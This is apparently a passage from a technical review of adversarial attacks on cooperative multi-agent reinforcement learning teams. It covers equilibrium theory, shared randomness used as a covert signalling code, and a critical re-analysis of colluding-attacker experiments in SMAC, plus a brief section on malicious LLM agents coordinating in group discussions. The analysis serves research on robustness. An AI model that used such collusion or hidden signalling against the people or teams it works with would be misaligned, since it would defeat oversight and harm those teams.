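Niu and colleagues define their attackers' policies as functions of the current observation alone, so their formal model allows this exception. However, their algorithm resets "hidden states" at the start of each episode, which suggests that the trained networks had some memory.

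### Two sites and a defender that adapts

An adaptive defender can exploit predictable attackers. Suppose each attacker chooses one of two sites, A or B, and a defender guards one of them. The attack succeeds only if every attacker chooses the unguarded site. The defender knows how likely the attackers are to choose each site, as it might after long training against them, but it doesn't see their choices in advance.

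Attackers who share a coin toss can all go to A on heads and to B on tails. Wherever the defender stands, they succeed half the time. They can't do better, because the defender could also toss a coin, and then any attack would fail at least half the time.

Without a shared coin, let attacker $i$ go to A with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. The attack succeeds with probability $s_A = \prod_i p_i$ if the defender leaves A open, and with probability $s_B = \prod_i (1-p_i)$ if it leaves B open. The defender picks whichever is smaller. For any $p_i$, the product $p_i(1-p_i)$ is at most ¼, so

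$$s_A\, s_B = \prod_{i=1}^m p_i(1-p_i) \le \frac{1}{4^m}, \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad \min(s_A, s_B) \le \frac{1}{2^m}$$

Attackers reach this bound if each tosses a separate fair coin. Two attackers then succeed a quarter of the time, three an eighth and four a sixteenth, whereas attackers who share a coin succeed half the time, however many there are. Farina proves the two-attacker case using a game in which two players win if both their pennies match the opponent's. This is the same game, with the opponent's penny representing the site left open.

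Here the attackers' success without a coin falls as their number $m$ grows. This is consistent with the argument that an extra attacker can't hurt, because that argument assumes the reward stays the same as attackers are added. In this case the attack needs every attacker to take part, so what counts as success changes with $m$.

### Team-maxmin equilibrium

von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, introduced the solution concept for this kind of game. Their vocabulary is the reverse of the one used for attacks on cooperative agents. The "team" is the group of players with a common goal who can't coordinate their random choices, which here means the attackers. The "adversary" is their single opponent, here the defending team treated as one player.

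Let $u$ be the attackers' payoff, $x_i$ a probability distribution over attacker $i$'s actions, and $y$ the defender's strategy. In a team-maxmin equilibrium, the attackers choose separate distributions that maximise their payoff against the defender's best reply:

$$v_{\text{ind}} = \max_{x_1, \dots, x_m} \; \min_y \; \mathbb{E}\,[u]$$

The correlated version lets them choose one distribution $p$ over joint actions:

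$$v_{\text{cor}} = \max_{p} \; \min_y \; \mathbb{E}\,[u]$$

Separate distributions are a special case of joint ones, so $v_{\text{cor}} \ge v_{\text{ind}}$. In the two-site game with two attackers, $v_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and $v_{\text{ind}} = \tfrac{1}{4}$.

A team-maxmin equilibrium always exists in finite games, and *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) extends existence to some games with infinitely many strategies. It is also the best Nash equilibrium for the attackers. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its strategy alone, but the result can still be very bad for the attackers. Suppose both attackers always go to A and the defender guards A. An attacker that moves to B by itself still fails, so no player has a reason to change and the attack never succeeds. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) uses a game of this kind to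 show that the worst Nash equilibrium can be worth 0 to the attackers when the team-maxmin equilibrium is worth ¼. Attackers that improve their policies one at a time can therefore get stuck at 0, even with a common reward and plenty of training.

The order in which the two sides commit also matters. In ordinary two-player zero-sum games, the minimax theorem guarantees the same value whoever commits first, but Farina shows that this fails for attackers without a shared coin. They get ¼ if they commit first and ½ if the defender does. A defender that commits first can do no better than guard each site half the time, and the attackers can then agree to go to A every time, which requires no coin.

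A defender that has committed is a frozen team, so the earlier result applies. The value of a shared coin therefore depends on who adapts last. When developers put a team through adversarial training and then freeze it, new attackers adapt last and gain nothing from the coin. The coin can matter a lot if the attackers are fixed and the team goes on learning against them.

### How much a shared coin can be worth

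Basilico and colleagues call the ratio $v_{\text{cor}}/v_{\text{ind}}$ the price of uncorrelation. If each of $m$ attackers has $k$ actions and the payoffs lie between 0 and 1, they prove that

$$\frac{v_{\text{cor}}}{v_{\text{ind}}} \le k^{\,m-1}$$

(In the paper's notation, the bound is $m^{n-2}$, where $m$ is the number of actions and $n$ is the number of players, including the defender.) The two-site game has $k = 2$ and a ratio of $2^{m-1}$, so it meets the bound exactly. The generalisation to $k$ sites also meets it exactly. In that game, the defender has to leave one site open, and the attackers succeed only if they all pick it. Their probability of success is $1/k$ with a shared draw and $1/k^m$ without one.

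The proof that the ratio can't be larger turns the best correlated plan $p$ into independent strategies that the attackers can use. Attacker 1 plays each of its actions as often as the plan does, and every other attacker picks with equal probability among the actions that the plan ever gives it. If the plan uses some joint action with probability $q$, attacker 1 plays its part in it with probability at least $q$, and each of the other $m-1$ attackers plays its part with probability at least $1/k$. The joint action therefore comes up with probability at least $q/k^{m-1}$. No payoff is negative, so combinations outside the plan can't lower the expected payoff, and the attackers keep at least $1/k^{m-1}$ of the plan's value against any defence.

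The ratio can exaggerate the loss because it depends on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 1 to every payoff in the two-site game doesn't change how anyone should play, but the values become 1.5 and 1.25, and the ratio drops from 2 to 1.2. The difference in success probability is safer to compare across tasks. It is a quarter with two attackers and approaches a half with many.

The worst case also seems to be rare. Basilico and colleagues generated 100 random games for each of many sizes, with two to four players against one opponent, and the average ratio stayed close to 1. For two players, it settled at about 1.15 as the number of actions grew. This figure slightly overstates the loss, because they could only calculate a lower bound for the uncorrelated value in larger games. When payoffs are random, players seldom all need to do the same thing at once. In one structured class of games,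 which models firms competing on price, shared randomness seemed to become more important as the number of actions grew.

A shared coin doesn't raise attackers' expected total payoff when their payoffs simply add up. *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* (Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals, 2026) studies a team facing several independent adversaries, such as rangers facing poachers. Each adversary's payoff depends on its own action and the team's actions, but not on what the other adversaries do. The paper proves that a correlated plan has the same expected value as separate strategies in which each adversary uses each action as often as it does under the plan. If two attackers in the two-site game each earn a point for reaching the unguarded site, whatever the other does, they average one point in total whether they share a coin or flip separate ones.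 Sharing a coin only makes the total more variable, since they then score either two points or none. Whether shared randomness can help therefore may depend on the adversary reward an experimenter chooses. It is more likely to help when the reward is the chance of winning a battle that takes several attackers to sabotage than when it is the sum of the damage each attacker does separately.

### Using a coin as a code

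In games with several moves, shared randomness can also help attackers share information. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two attackers and one defender. One attacker sees a random bit and then publicly shows a 0 or a 1. The other attacker and the defender each guess the random bit, and the attackers win only if the other attacker is right and the defender is wrong.

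Without a shared coin, the defender can learn anything from the public signal that the partner can. The attackers win a quarter of the time, the same as if both sides guessed blindly. With a secret shared coin, the first attacker shows the true bit on heads and the opposite on tails. The partner knows the toss, so it always recovers the bit. The defender can't learn anything about the bit from the signal, so it guesses wrong half the time, and the attackers win half their games. Carminati and colleagues score a win as 1 and a loss as −1, so their values for the two cases are −½ and 0.

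Attackers inside a SMAC team could use their visible actions as such a code to pass observations to each other, even if the team had learned to read their behaviour. They wouldn't need the secrecy against a frozen defender. If the defender always believed the signal, the first attacker could always show the opposite of the true bit, and the pair would win every time.

A shared coin is easy to get. Farina points out that players don't even need to talk beforehand if they have a common signal, such as a clock, that each can feed into the same random number generator. Attackers who pool their observations will often have a shared coin anyway, since any random detail that the defender can't see or predict can serve as one.

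Attackers may not learn to use shared randomness, even when it would help them. Celli, Bongo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Coordination in Adversarial Sequential Team Games via Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the usual algorithms give each player a separate policy and no common signal, so even in the two-choice game these players can't do better than ¼. Their own algorithm draws a random signal before each game, shows it to every team member and keeps it fixed until the game ends. The signals mean nothing at first, but during training the members learn to associate each one with a joint plan. They reached near-optimal coordinated play in games where earlier algorithms fell short. Attackers trained with QMIX or MAPPO in their usual form have no such signal, so experiments with these methods give little evidence of what shared randomness could add.

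### Computing the equilibria

How hard it is to compute an equilibrium depends on how many players each side has and on what they can coordinate. For games with a single simultaneous move, *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) settled the last open case, in which both sides have several players.

| Situation | What one computes | Difficulty | Source |
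|---|---|---|---|
| One against one, single move | Nash equilibrium | Polynomial | Anagnostides and colleagues |
| Several against one, single move | Any Nash equilibrium | CLS-complete | Anagnostides and colleagues |
| Several against one, single move | Team-maxmin equilibrium | NP-hard | Anagnostides and colleagues |
| Several against one, single move | Correlated version | Linear programme over all joint actions | Basilico and colleagues |
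| Several against several, single move | Any Nash equilibrium | PPAD-complete, even two against two | Anagnostides and colleagues |
| Several against several, many moves | Best separate strategies | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | Carminati and colleagues |
| Several against several, many moves | Correlated version | $\Delta_2^P$-complete | Carminati and colleagues |

PPAD and the smaller class CLS contain problems that always have a solution but no known efficient general method for finding it. $\Sigma_2^P$ contains questions of the form "is there a plan that works against every reply?", and $\Delta_2^P$ contains problems that one could solve efficiently given a fast solver for NP problems.

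In single-move games, a shared coin makes the attackers' planning much easier and more rewarding. The linear programme still grows quickly as attackers are added, and four attackers with ten actions each already have 10,000 joint actions. *Team Belief DAG* (2022) shows that in games with many moves, planning is NP-hard with or without a shared coin, even against a single opponent.

These are worst cases, and approximate answers can often be found. Maddila and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm that finds an approximate Nash equilibrium in polynomial time for several players against one, and they extend it to several independent adversaries whose payoffs add up. But the equilibrium it finds may be one of the bad ones. Basilico and colleagues gave a general-purpose solver an hour per game to find the team-maxmin equilibrium itself. It mostly found the exact solution for up to 15 actions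 each with two players against one, but only for up to five actions each with three or four against one.

For games with many moves, Carminati and colleagues' method for the correlated version works fastest when the members of each side have nearly the same information. The size of their representation grows in proportion to

$$|\mathcal{H}|\,(b+1)^{k+1}$$

where $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of positions in the game, $b$ is the largest number of actions at any decision and $k$ measures how much the members' information differs. Attackers with very different views, who have the most to gain from sharing them, are therefore also the hardest to plan for when they can't.

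The result for two against two matters most for a defending team that adapts, because such a team usually has several members who, like the attackers, can't coordinate their random choices. Anagnostides and colleagues show that, unless P = PPAD, no algorithm can find approximate equilibria of all such games in time polynomial in both the size of the game and the precision required. They think this explains an earlier finding that certain natural learning algorithms fail to converge even in two-against-two games. A team and its attackers that keep learning against each other may therefore never converge.

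## What attackers gain by sharing observations

In theory, the gain from sharing observations can be zero or any positive amount, so only experiments can show how large it is in a particular task. Niu and colleagues ran the main direct test, comparing equal numbers of attackers with and without access to each other's observations. Sharing raised the adversary reward in all twelve comparisons, but never by much more than 6%, and by less than 2% in half of them.

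### Attackers with and without a common view

Niu and colleagues used four SMAC battles: 8m, MMM, 1c3s5z and 1c3s6z_vs_1c3s5z. In the last, the team has an extra Zealot, giving it ten units against nine. For each battle, they used MAPPO to train one team with no attackers present, then froze it. Two, three or four of its members then became attackers.

For the attackers that do not share observations, Niu and colleagues adapted five adversarial-policy methods that other researchers had designed for a single attacker. Two are Gleave and colleagues' method and Adversarial Minority Influence. A third, by Xian Wu and colleagues, disturbs the observation features to which a victim is most sensitive. Wenbo Guo and colleagues' 2021 method trains the attacker to lower the victims' reward while raising its own, and IMAP gives the attacker a bonus for exploring. In the adapted versions, the attackers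 are independent, and each sees only its own observation and picks its own action. Niu and colleagues do not specify whether the attackers learned together on a common reward or separately.

The attackers that share observations build on Adversarial Minority Influence and add a component that merges what they all see. This component is a Transformer encoder, a kind of network best known from language models. It treats the attackers' observations as a sequence, much as a language model treats the words of a sentence. Niu and colleagues decided against the simplest method, stringing the observations together and feeding them into one network, because such a network does not represent how the attackers relate to each other, for example their positions or unit types, and works poorly when the number of attackers changes.

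The core of a Transformer encoder is an operation called self-attention. From each observation $o_i$, the encoder computes three lists of numbers: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The match between attacker $i$'s query and attacker $j$'s key determines how much of $j$'s value goes into $i$'s result:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j} w_{ij}\, v_j$$

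Here $d$ is the length of the queries, and the weights $w_{ij}$ add up to 1 for each attacker. If all the weights were equal, $h_i$ would be a plain average of the values. Training can make the weights depend on what the attackers see. For example, an attacker that sees no enemies could learn to take most of its information from a partner that sees several. The encoder runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, and the same encoder works for any number of attackers.

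The results together form a shared representation $\mathbf{H}_t$. Each attacker receives it alongside its own observation, so its policy has the form

$$\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i, \mathbf{H}_t)$$

After each batch of battles, PPO (the learning rule behind MAPPO) adjusts the attackers' policy and the encoder in the same update to raise the adversary reward. The encoder has no other training target, so the attackers learn to pass on whatever helped them earn reward, even if it doesn't describe the battlefield accurately.

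All the attacks used the same basic network, with one hidden layer of 64 units, and the same learning rate and PPO settings. The attackers that shared observations had a perfect communication channel, which worked at every step and carried no penalty for use.

### Twelve comparisons

The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the adversary reward over five random seeds. The "best independent" column reports the highest-scoring of the five methods without sharing in each row.

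| Battle | Attackers | Adversarial Minority Influence | Best independent | With sharing | Gain over best independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s6z_vs_1c3s5z | 2 | 16.39 ± 0.21 | 16.39 ± 0.21 | 17.31 ± 0.20 | 5.6% |
| 1c3s6z_vs_1c3s5z | 3 | 18.28 ± 0.03 | 18.28 ± 0.03 | 18.70 ± 0.06 | 2.3% |
| 1c3s6z_vs_1c3s5z | 4 | 17.64 ± 0.56 | 18.24 ± 0.23 | 19.41 ± 0.05 | 6.4% |
| 1c3s5z | 2 | 15.98 ± 0.02 | 16.02 ± 0.01 | 17.05 ± 0.01 | 6.4% |
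| 1c3s5z | 3 | 17.43 ± 0.06 | 17.43 ± 0.06 | 18.17 ± 0.08 | 4.2% |
| 1c3s5z | 4 | 18.59 ± 0.01 | 18.59 ± 0.01 | 18.87 ± 0.16 | 1.5% |
| 8m | 2 | 13.29 ± 0.29 | 13.29 ± 0.29 | 13.68 ± 0.04 | 2.9% |
| 8m | 3 | 15.29 ± 0.11 | 15.49 ± 0.02 | 15.58 ± 0.03 | 0.6% |
| 8m | 4 | 16.69 ± 0.39 | 16.86 ± 0.11 | 17.07 ± 0.02 | 1.2% |
| MMM | 2 | 15.34 ± 0.04 | 15.51 ± 0.41 | 15.66 ± 0.09 | 1.0% |
| MMM | 3 | 17.75 ± 0.03 | 17.75 ± 0.03 | 18.01 ± 0.06 | 1.5% |
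| MMM | 4 | 19.14 ± 0.02 | 19.14 ± 0.02 | 19.16 ± 0.01 | 0.1% |

Sharing improves the result in all twelve comparisons, which would be unlikely if it had no effect. In ten of them, the gain is larger than either standard deviation. In the other two, MMM with two and with four attackers, it is no larger than the variation between runs. The comparison is also slightly biased against sharing, because it uses the best of five competing methods, chosen after the results were known. On average over all twelve rows, sharing adds 0.47 points to the best independent result and 0.57 to Adversarial Minority Influence, the method it extends.

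The average gain from sharing is still less than half the average gap between the best and worst of the five independent methods, which is 1.2 points. On MMM with two attackers, for example, the independent methods range from 13.77 to 15.51, and sharing adds only 0.15 to the best of them. The paper's conclusion that its attacks "substantially" improve on attacks without collusion therefore seems too strong. Variants in which the attackers act only part of the time earned less than the constant attack with sharing, and a detector usually flagged them less often.

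Sharing helped most in the two battles with Zealots. Niu and colleagues attribute this to these battles being more complex than 8m and MMM, with mixed unit types and formations. That explanation fits 8m, where every unit is a Marine, but it fits MMM less well, since MMM has three unit types, as many as 1c3s5z. The two Zealot battles also differ by only one unit, so the larger gains come from two nearly identical battles.

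Sharing observations improves on the best independent method by an average of 0.62 points with two attackers, 0.38 with three and 0.42 with four. The gain shows no upward trend as the group grows, even though each attacker then receives more observations from the others.

A maximum on the reward may hide part of the effect of sharing. SMAC normally scales the team's reward so that the maximum is about 20, which is what Lin and colleagues' team earned without an attack. If the adversary reward has the same maximum, four independent attackers on MMM earned 19.14 and had almost nothing left to gain. In 1c3s6z_vs_1c3s5z, four independent attackers were 1.76 points short of 20, and sharing closed two thirds of that gap, although it raised the reward by only 6.4%. But a maximum can't explain the small gain in 8m, where two independent attackers earned only 13.29 and sharing added just 0.39.

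SMAC's observations may be another reason for the small gains. Members of a team start close together, so the attackers' views overlap heavily at first. They learn more from each other once they separate, but their observations are then harder to combine, because SMAC reports positions relative to the observer. If a partner out of sight reports an enemy four units to its east, an attacker can locate the enemy only if it knows the partner's position, which it would have to infer from other information. Measuring how much the attackers' views overlapped would help test this explanation, but Niu and colleagues did not do this.

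### Sharing or one more attacker

The same results also show how much the attackers gain when one more joins them. The table below gives both gains in points of adversary reward. Its last two columns compare groups that share their observations.

| Battle | Sharing, 2 attackers | Sharing, 3 attackers | Sharing, 4 attackers | Third attacker | Fourth attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s6z_vs_1c3s5z | 0.92 | 0.42 | 1.17 | 1.39 | 0.71 |
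| 1c3s5z | 1.03 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 1.12 | 0.70 |
| 8m | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 1.90 | 1.49 |
| MMM | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 2.35 | 1.15 |

In every battle, adding a third attacker gained more points than sharing observations did at any group size. The difference was small in 1c3s5z, where the third attacker added 1.12 points and sharing added at most 1.03. It was larger in MMM, at 2.35 points compared with at most 0.26 from sharing.

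Attackers that shared their observations earned less reward than a larger group that didn't in seven of eight comparisons. In 8m, for example, two sharing attackers earned 13.68, while three independent ones earned 15.49. The exception was 1c3s6z_vs_1c3s5z, where three sharing attackers earned 18.70 and the best result for four independent ones was 18.24. Adding a fourth independent attacker did not raise the best score there, because Adversarial Minority Influence, the best method with three, lost reward, although the other four methods gained.

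However, each new attacker also leaves the team with one fewer loyal member, and Niu and colleagues ran no control for that loss, so we can't tell how much of the 1.39 points comes from the attacker's learned behaviour. The gain from sharing doesn't have this problem, because the number of attackers stays the same. A third attacker may add little beyond the loss of a loyal member, and sharing may account for a good part of what the attackers achieve through learned behaviour.

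### What the ablation isolates

To find out which part of the design produced the gain, Niu and colleagues compared three versions of the attack in 1c3s6z_vs_1c3s5z:

- no sharing, for which they used Adversarial Minority Influence;
- sharing with a plain average of all the attackers' observations;
- sharing with the Transformer encoder.

Niu and colleagues report keeping the training procedure, network size and settings the same. With two, three and four attackers, the training curves show the Transformer performing best, averaging second and no sharing worst. They conclude that averaging improves on no sharing because the attackers share information, and that the Transformer improves on averaging because it can capture the structure of the group. They give no final figures for averaging, so readers can't tell from the ablation how much each step contributes.

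The second step is easier to interpret with two attackers. Suppose that in the averaging version each attacker also receives its own observation, as it does in the full method. The average of two observations is $\bar o = (o_1 + o_2)/2$, so the first attacker can recover exactly what the second one sees:

$$o_2 = 2\bar o - o_1$$

Two attackers with the average therefore have all the information that the Transformer could give them. The Transformer still did better, so with two attackers its advantage must come from presenting the information in a form that the policy network can use more easily, or from the encoder's extra capacity. With three or more attackers, subtraction gives only the sum of the others' observations. The average then loses information, so it is harder to tell whether the Transformer's advantage comes from more information or from one of these other sources.

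The information-sharing theorem therefore can't explain why averaging and the Transformer perform differently with two attackers, since that difference comes from how well each method learns. Better learning could also explain some of the improvement from no sharing to averaging, because each attacker's network receives a larger input and learns together with the others through the merged signal. Some of that improvement might remain if the attackers trained this way and then lost contact during the attack.

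The version without sharing may also differ from the others in more than sharing. Niu and colleagues write that their attack builds on Adversarial Minority Influence, but their published training algorithm leaves out that method's predictor and oracle and updates the attackers on the adversary reward alone. If the published algorithm is complete, going from no sharing to averaging also removes the influence bonus. Li and colleagues found that the bonus made a single attacker stronger overall, so the comparison may understate what sharing adds.

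Three more versions of the test would better isolate the effect of sharing observations. In the first, the attackers would train together on a common reward, with the full state available to the value network, but each would act only on its own observation. Comparing this version with the sharing attack would separate the effect of joint training from that of shared observations. The second would keep the Transformer but feed it the partners' observations from a different battle, so the network would be the same size but the extra input would be useless. In the third, attackers trained with sharing would lose the channel at the start of the attack. A large drop in reward would show that they were using each other's observations, although some of the drop could come from the unfamiliar input.

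### Reward, defeats and a single team per battle

Niu and colleagues report adversary reward but not win rates, so it is unclear whether sharing made the team lose more often. SMAC's usual team reward counts damage and kills as well as wins, so it can differ a lot from one defeat to the next. In 8m, each of the eight enemy Marines has 45 health points. A team that wins earns 360 for damage, 80 for kills and 200 for winning, or 640 in total. A team that loses after killing seven enemies and leaving the last with one health point earns 359 + 70 = 429. A losing team can earn anything from nothing to two thirds of the maximum. The adversary reward of Li and colleagues counts losses on both sides, so it also varies between defeats. Even once the team always loses, attackers can keep raising this reward by making the defeats more one-sided.

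In 8m, two attackers gain 0.39 points by sharing observations, which could mean up to six more defeats in every hundred battles or none. This assumes that the adversary reward mirrors the usual team reward and has a maximum of 20, so the bonus for a defeat is worth 200/640 of 20, or 6.25 points.

The team may have lost nearly every battle even when the attackers did not share observations, so sharing could have added few defeats. In the idealised battle from the first section, the team would lose if two members simply disappeared. The remaining six Marines, even with perfect aim, would face 51 enemy shots, and 48 are enough to kill them all. In MMM, battles against the sharing attackers lasted 50 to 55 steps on average, far below the usual limit of 150, so they must normally have ended with one side dead. If that side was nearly always the team, with or without sharing, the experiment measured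 only how badly it lost. The best case for checking whether sharing affects how often the team loses is 1c3s6z_vs_1c3s5z with two attackers, because the team starts with an extra unit. Sharing raised the reward by 5.6% there, but no win rate is available.

The standard deviations also leave out variation in the victims' training. Niu and colleagues trained a single team for each battle and used it in every experiment, so the twelve comparisons involve only four victims, two of which played almost the same battle. The five seeds show how much attacker training varies against each team, but a team trained from another starting point might have different weaknesses. For example, attackers might need each other's observations to exploit one team but not another.

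Niu and colleagues may also have tuned the sharing attack more than the methods they compared it with. The paper lists three values for each of two of the attack's settings, the number of heads and a coefficient, but mostly single values for the other methods' settings. If they chose the best combination separately for each battle, that choice could explain part of a 1% or 2% gain. The number of heads may depend on the number of attackers, though, which would leave less room for tuning.

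All the evidence comes from SMAC and from teams that do not adapt. Sharing observations seems to give attackers a small but real increase in reward in the Zealot battles and little or nothing in MMM. The gain could be much larger in a task where the right action depends on combining two distant views, which these four battles were not designed to require.

### Sharing experience during training

Attackers can also share records of past play while they learn. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tested this against frozen teams of predators that cooperate to catch faster prey. The attackers control the prey rather than any of the predators. This experiment predates Niu and colleagues' and addresses a different problem. The prey can't see all the predators, and a policy that has to handle every possible view may learn badly.

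The SUB-PLAY method trains a separate policy for each number of predators a prey can see. A prey facing three predators has four policies, for seeing none, one, two or three of them, and switches policies as the number in view changes. Each policy has a simpler task but gets only part of the training data. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, the four situations made up 4%, 8%, 24% and 65% of all steps, so two of the policies had very little data to learn from.

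The remedy is to copy records between the policies. A record holds an observation, the actions, the reward and the next observation. When a prey makes a record in situation $\hat k$, it also stores a copy for the policy of situation $k$ with probability

$$\min\!\left(1,\; (\lambda - f_k + \sigma)^{|\hat k - k| / \sqrt{K}}\right)$$

where $f_k$ is how often situation $k$ occurs, σ is the standard deviation of these frequencies, $K$ is the number of situations and λ is a constant, set to 0.5. (This is the rule for situations that make up at most λ of all steps; common ones receive fewer copies.) With the frequencies above, σ is about 0.24. A record from a moment when the prey sees one predator has an 84% chance of reaching the policy for seeing none, and a record from a moment when it sees all three has a 59% chance. Rare situations receive the most copies, and they come mainly from similar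 ones.

In the ablation, two prey faced three predators. Both sides had learned with MADDPG, which also uses centralised training and decentralised execution. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the predators caught the prey, so lower figures mean a better attack. In the first two columns, the environment hid the predators at random 25% or 50% of the time. In the next two, prey could see only up to a given distance, and in the last, a forest hid whatever was inside it.

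| Attack | 25% hidden | 50% hidden | Sight 0.5 | Sight 2.0 | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, as in Gleave and colleagues' method | 78.2 | 72.7 | 72.8 | 67.0 | 71.8 |
| Separate policies | 83.0 | 75.9 | 76.5 | 70.8 | 83.5 |
| Separate policies, shared records | 61.7 | 62.7 | 70.0 | 67.2 | 68.8 |
| Separate policies, best versions kept | 73.1 | 70.8 | 73.5 | 67.7 | 56.1 |
| All three | 57.9 | 58.3 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 48.9 |

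Separate policies alone did worse than a single policy in all five conditions. Adding shared records to the separate policies cut the catch rate by 4 to 21 percentage points. The last component tests each policy as it learns and keeps the best version so far, which guards against sudden drops in performance. With that component in place, sharing records cut the catch rate by a further 7 to 17 points, so the two components help in different ways.

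These gains look much larger than those in SMAC, but they come from each prey copying its records between its own policies. No prey learns what another has seen, and during the attack each chooses its policy from its own view. In the terms used here, the prey are independent attackers that trained together. Copying makes up for a shortage of data that the division into separate policies created, so part of the improvement only undoes the harm from that division. It does not change the best policy a prey could have.

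Ma and colleagues' experiments give a more direct clue about the value of observations. The predators caught the prey in 62.6% of episodes when the prey could see every predator at all times, and in 63.8% when the prey could see none. The prey had learned to flee to the edge of the map at full speed and stay there, which takes little knowledge of where the predators are, so another prey's view would hardly improve such an attack. The prey did collide with predators more often when they couldn't see them, 4.5 times per episode against 3.3, so the observations were of some use.

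Hiding a quarter of the observations even made the attack better than hiding none, with a catch rate of 57.9%. The best possible policy can't be worse with full observations, because a prey that sees everything could ignore part of it. Ma and colleagues suggest that hiding some of the input simplifies learning, although the full method also works differently at the two extremes, where only one of the separate policies is used. If they are right, sharing observations helps attackers but also makes learning harder, because each attacker has to learn from a longer input. An experiment like Niu and colleagues' then measures the net effect, and the information itself may be worth more than the measured gain.

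### Teams of language-model agents

Attackers in teams of language-model agents can coordinate through what they write. In *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five agents, two of them malicious, discuss questions and vote on the answers. In the coordinated version, each malicious agent considered its ally's latest argument and either backed it or introduced a new one. The team usually answered fewer questions correctly than when the two acted independently, although most of the difference came from one of the three language models. This result doesn't isolate the effect of sharing, because coordination changed the malicious agents' instructions as well as their information. The agents also followed prompts and did not learn by reinforcement. Tighter coordination may not always do more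 harm. In *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025) simulated groups of malicious agents on social media and shopping platforms. Groups in which a leader assigned the tasks did less damage than groups whose members watched each other and decided for themselves.

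## When uncoordinated attackers obstruct each other

In Niu and colleagues' 1c3s6z_vs_1c3s5z battle, independent attackers using Adversarial Minority Influence earned an average adversary reward of 18.28 with three attackers but only 17.64 with four. The best four-attacker policy can't be worse than the best three-attacker one, because the fourth attacker could play as the loyal team member it replaced would have. So either the drop is due to chance, or the four attackers failed to learn a better policy that was available to them. Niu and colleagues suggest that attackers without collusion "might interfere with each other" and so disturb their learning, but they ran no experiment to test this.

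### One fall in forty steps

The published results include 40 cases of adding one attacker, with five independent methods each going from two attackers to three and from three to four in four battles. The reward rose in 39 of them. The exception was Adversarial Minority Influence, which lost 0.64 points in one battle when a fourth attacker was added. The other four methods gained between 0.42 and 1.42 points from the fourth attacker in that battle.

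The standard deviation over five seeds was 0.03 with three attackers and 0.56 with four, so the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.03^2 + 0.56^2}{5}} \approx 0.25$$

and the fall is about 2.5 standard errors. With so few runs, that gives a p-value of about 0.065 (Welch's t-test). The fall would miss the usual 5% threshold even if it were the only comparison, and it is the one fall among 40.

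Given the mean and standard deviation, though, at least three of the five runs with four attackers must have earned less than the three-attacker average, so one unlucky run can't explain the result. If this method had gained as much from the fourth attacker as the other methods did on average, it would have reached about 19.3. So something probably did go wrong in training.

The cause may have been specific to Adversarial Minority Influence. Gleave and colleagues' attack is the same method without the influence bonus, and Niu and colleagues ran both with the same network size and PPO settings. In the same battle, Gleave and colleagues' attack gained 1.42 points from the fourth attacker. If independent attackers generally obstructed each other there, both attacks should have done worse. The bonus depends on a predictor and an oracle that learn at the same time as the attacker. With four attackers,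 two might earn bonuses for pushing the same teammate towards different actions. This is a guess, because the paper does not explain how the bonus was extended to several attackers.

The variation between runs is a better hint of interference than the single fall. The standard deviation exceeded 0.20 in 21 of 60 settings for the independent methods, but in none of the 12 settings for the attack with shared observations. Independent training therefore seems less reliable. If interference were the cause, large standard deviations should become more common as the group grows, but they show no clear trend. They occurred in 8 of 20 settings with two attackers, 4 of 20 with three and 9 of 20 with four. More careful tuning of the attack with shared observations could also explain the difference.

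Counting falls in adversary reward is a poor way to look for interference, because each new attacker also removes a loyal member from the team, which by itself raises the reward. Attackers could obstruct each other in all 40 steps and only make the rises smaller. The attackers with shared observations had no falls in their eight steps, but this means little. If their chance of a fall were also 1 in 40, they would have none in eight steps 82% of the time.

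### How learners get in each other's way

Several attackers facing a frozen team are a cooperative team, so research on cooperative learners applies to them. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) distinguished two types of learners. Independent learners learn the value of their own actions and ignore what the others do, while joint-action learners observe the others and learn the value of every combination of actions. Independent learners can obstruct each other in several ways.

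Each attacker's environment includes the other attackers, so it changes as they learn. Suppose two attackers need to block the same door, but one stands at the left door and the other at the right. Each finds out that its partner's door would have been better, so both switch and end up at different doors again.

A common reward also doesn't show who earned it. Suppose each of $m$ attackers adds a varying amount of damage to the total, with variance $\sigma^2$, independently of the rest. An attacker comparing two of its own actions, which differ by δ in average damage, has to detect that difference through noise of variance $(m-1)\sigma^2$ from its partners. The number of trials it needs grows in proportion to

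$$\frac{(m-1)\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

so an attacker with three partners needs three times as many trials as an attacker with one.

Exploration adds to the noise. Learners have to try actions that currently look bad, and each such trial can spoil the result for everyone. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, point out that if each of $n$ agents explores with probability ε, at least one of them explores with probability

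$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If each agent explores independently with probability ε = 0.1, the chance that at least one explores at a given step is 19% for two agents, 27% for three and 34% for four. An agent that reacts too quickly to a partner's exploratory action may abandon a good policy, and that change then disrupts the other agents' learning.

The most serious problem occurs when an action is rewarded only if every attacker takes it. Suppose each attacker can strike or wait. If all strike, they earn 10. If all wait, they earn 4, and any mixture earns nothing. Early in training, each attacker strikes with probability 1/3, as it would if it chose uniformly among three actions, two of which counted as waiting.

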